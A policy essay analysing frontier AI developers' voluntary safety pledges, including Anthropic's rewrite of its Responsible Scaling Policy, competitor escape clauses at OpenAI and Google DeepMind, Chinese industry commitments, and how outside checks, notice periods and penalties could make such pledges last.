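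Publishing a framework is a fairly low standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve existing frameworks using principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that copied the best practices of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. This gap suggests that most companies could promise far more without inventing anything new. Many of the commitments were also too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them.

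These grades measure how much companies promise, and much less is known about whether they keep those promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes outside assessments of compliance as limited. Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there is no standard external audit.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise

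Anthropic's safety policy was the template for many of these frameworks. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general promise. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but now promises to delay a future model in only two situations.

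Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, and only for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. If every competitor with a similarly capable model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is probably when a promise to stop would matter most.

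| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Pause training; as a last resort, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Delay only with a clear lead or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
| Security against theft by states | Required for models that dramatically speed up AI research | A recommendation for the whole industry |
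| Public reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when a model comes out | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some internal models |
| Outside review | Yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same, plus a full review of heavily redacted reports on the most capable models |
| Notice of changes to the policy | Before they take effect | Before or on the day they take effect |

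Anthropic mainly argued that one company's restraint might make the world less safe. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would be unable to do safety research. Semafor cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

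Anthropic's (2026) announcement gave further reasons. The company had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and a company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards without government help.

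In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund set out the case against the change. The old promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have led others to act. A company that reports an unacceptable risk but justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. Some people also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe that the promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open.

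On balance, though, they came to support it because they thought admitting a constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour. The old policy had also given Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund's argument is a good defence of Anthropic's openness but a weaker one of how little the company still promises. They themselves suggested that Anthropic could have committed to minimum spending on safety or to board approval before releasing very capable models. It could also have promised a short pause regardless of what rivals did.

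Anthropic later paused in this way without having promised to. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the next model's weights, and that no incident had forced the delay. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is some evidence against the view that a company cannot afford to stop alone, although six weeks is short and share prices rise for many reasons.

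The delay is evidence that a company can drop a promise and still show restraint. But Anthropic could have gone ahead with the training without breaking its word. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force since July states only that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its two promises do not cover.

Those two promises may soon matter. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic had judged the day before that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Once a model meets it, whether Anthropic has to delay that model will depend on how close its rivals are and how good their safeguards are. Anthropic itself will judge both, which will partly involve assessing models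 that other companies have not released.

### Escape clauses at other developers

Anthropic's old promise was also conditional. Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals were careless, whereas under the rewritten policy it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or far behind.

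OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the policy that introduced the clause the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

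Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them, but unlike OpenAI, it did not list conditions.

These clauses are realistic about competition, but they let one careless developer give the others grounds to relax their pledges. If a fourth company put out a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements, and Anthropic would have less reason to conclude that all its competitors were being careful. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, because it would first have to explain itself in public. A government that wants to use company policies as a minimum standard should therefore look at what companies would do in a close race, where their promises are weakest.

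### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study the risks of frontier AI. These commitments are closer to the White House commitments of 2023 than to the Seoul ones, because they include no risk thresholds and no promise to hold back a dangerous model.

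Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba signed the Seoul commitments, and no Chinese company signed the White House Accord of September 2026. Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, did sign at Seoul, and its model led open-weight systems on cybersecurity this autumn. If it had still not published its framework, outsiders could not know the level of risk at which it would stop.

Registering a public AI service under China's rules does not prove that its developer would stop developing a model that reached a dangerous capability. The Chinese developers' commitments could still help the two governments reach an agreement, since developers in both countries have now promised to test their models. Officials could start by asking companies in both countries to publish test results in the same format.

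### How outsiders limit restraint

Open-weight models make it especially hard for a few companies to hold back a capability. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for downloaded copies, and users can train away the model's refusals. If the leading companies withhold a dangerous capability and an open-weight model acquires it six months later, they have delayed public access by six months. The delay can still be valuable if software makers use it to fix the flaws that such a model would exploit.

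A rival can also use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without its safeguards. A pledge about how a company uses its own models does not prevent this. Keeping the most capable models internal would leave less to copy, but it would also hide them from the public and from most evaluators.

The effect of restraint depends on how much activity moves to outsiders and how dangerous it is there. Suppose signatories give up 100 units of risky activity. Outsiders take on 40 of them, and their weaker safeguards double the risk of each unit. Total risk then falls by 20. If outsiders take on 60 units, total risk rises by 20. Restraint reduces total risk only when the share that moves, multiplied by the outsiders' relative risk, is less than one. Anthropic's argument for its rewrite assumes that this product could exceed one.

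When a leading developer pauses, little activity probably moves to an outsider at first, because an outsider several months behind cannot immediately supply what the leading model would have done. The share that moves grows as the outsider catches up. This favours short pauses over open-ended ones, and it is another reason to doubt that Anthropic had to drop every unconditional promise.

Outsiders also make careful development more expensive. In the recommendations accompanying its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues that security should be able to stop the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers within the regime would not have to treat one another as threats. If Chinese developers and their government joined, American companies could in principle spend less on keeping them out, though they would still need to verify that nobody was stealing models.

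### Whether a broken pledge hurts or helps later talks

A broken pledge might make governments less willing to believe companies, or it might persuade governments that they need a law. European carmakers provide an example of the second effect. In 1998 they promised the European Commission that they would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. They missed the target by about 14 grams, and in 2009 the European Union adopted a binding limit of 130 grams, phased in by 2015, with fines for manufacturers that exceeded their individual targets.

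The carmakers' failure to keep their pledge led to a law because the failure was hard to dispute. They had accepted a numerical emissions target and a deadline, and officials had emissions figures for the cars sold. The European Commission had also warned that it might legislate if the pledge failed. Even so, the law came eleven years after the pledge. AI pledges rarely contain a numerical target, and governments may not have a decade to find out that the pledges have failed.

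Losing trust in companies does not always hurt negotiations. In the tobacco case, governments had learned that cigarette makers had tried to undermine the WHO, which made it easier to reject their voluntary code and insist on a treaty. Distrust is more harmful when an agreement depends on companies' cooperation, such as explaining what their models can do or letting inspectors see training runs.

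How a pledge fails also matters. Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that a company is sincere about safety. If half of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would openly rewrite a promise under competitive pressure, a rewrite should lower the officials' estimate to 48%. If 5% of sincere companies and 40% of insincere ones would secretly break the promise, discovering a secret breach should lower the estimate from 60% to 16%. These figures are invented, but openness should limit the damage to officials' trust whenever sincere companies are much less likely to cheat in secret than to change their policy in public.

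The effect of a failed pledge also depends on who loses faith in the company, because a domestic legislature can respond by regulating it, which a foreign government can't do. Anthropic's rewrite of its pledge could therefore strengthen the case for a US law while giving the Chinese government another reason to doubt American restraint.

To tell which effect is stronger, researchers would need to know what officials wanted before and after they learned of the breach. If broken pledges mainly convince officials that a law is needed, researchers would expect undecided legislators to support one, cite the breach in hearings and write the abandoned promise into a bill. If broken pledges mainly destroy trust, researchers would expect negotiators to reject company evidence they used to accept, or to demand inspections where a report had been enough. Other companies might also weaken their promises.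 Comparing similar countries or industries in which no company broke its word would help separate the effect of the breach from that of other events, such as an accident, that could change officials' minds at the same time.

Evidence on Anthropic's rewrite is still limited. Williams and Freund report a loss of trust among people who follow AI policy, but they did not measure it, and those people do not negotiate treaties. California and the EU had made safety frameworks part of their rules before the rewrite. Congress became more interested in an AI law in September 2026, but that was seven months after the rewrite and soon after the hacking incidents, which are a much better explanation.

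### Which safeguards address which failure

Outside checks, advance notice and penalties for leaving can all make a pledge last longer, but each works better against some failures than others.

| Failure | Outside checks | Notice before a change | A price for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories do not comply | The main remedy, if the checkers see more than public documents | Little use against a secret breach | Useful once somebody has found the breach |
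| Signatories rewrite the promise | Can establish what the company now does differently | Gives others time to object, adapt or legislate | The main remedy |
| Outsiders take the gains | Can test whether rivals really lack safeguards | Little use | May make things worse unless staying out also has a price |

The checks have to cover substance as well as procedure. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its main procedures, but a company can follow all of its procedures and still release a dangerous model. Embedded evaluators see more, and their reports could also help establish whether an escape clause applies. At present, a company that wants to invoke such a clause decides for itself how careless its rivals are.

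Anthropic gave very little notice of its biggest change, publishing version 3.0 of its policy on the day it took effect. The earlier policy had required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect, so if it complied, it did so by a few hours at most. Notice also matters for small changes. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. One of its reasons was that thefts by a small number of employees would add little to the risk it was worried about. But if it had needed to wait 90 days, it could not have changed the standard just before having to meet it.

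California's law requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. They must also publish any important change, with an explanation, within 30 days, so they can make a change before explaining it. Violations can lead to fines of up to $1 million, which is a small sum for companies of this size. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written separate documents to meet their legal duties. OpenAI's main safety policy includes practices that go beyond those duties, and such promises are probably the easiest to rewrite.

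A company could act alone to make its pledge expensive to abandon. For example, it could deposit money with an independent body and forfeit the deposit if it weakened its policy without notice. The deposit would have to exceed what the company expected to gain by racing, which could be enormous.

A heavy penalty for leaving a pledge can backfire if the problem is companies that never signed it. The penalty would bind careful companies while careless ones took their customers, and it would discourage others from signing. Companies that stay out must face penalties too, and imposing those requires governments' control over market access or chip exports. If American developers jointly tried to shut out their competitors themselves, they would give the plaintiffs in the antitrust case a much stronger argument.
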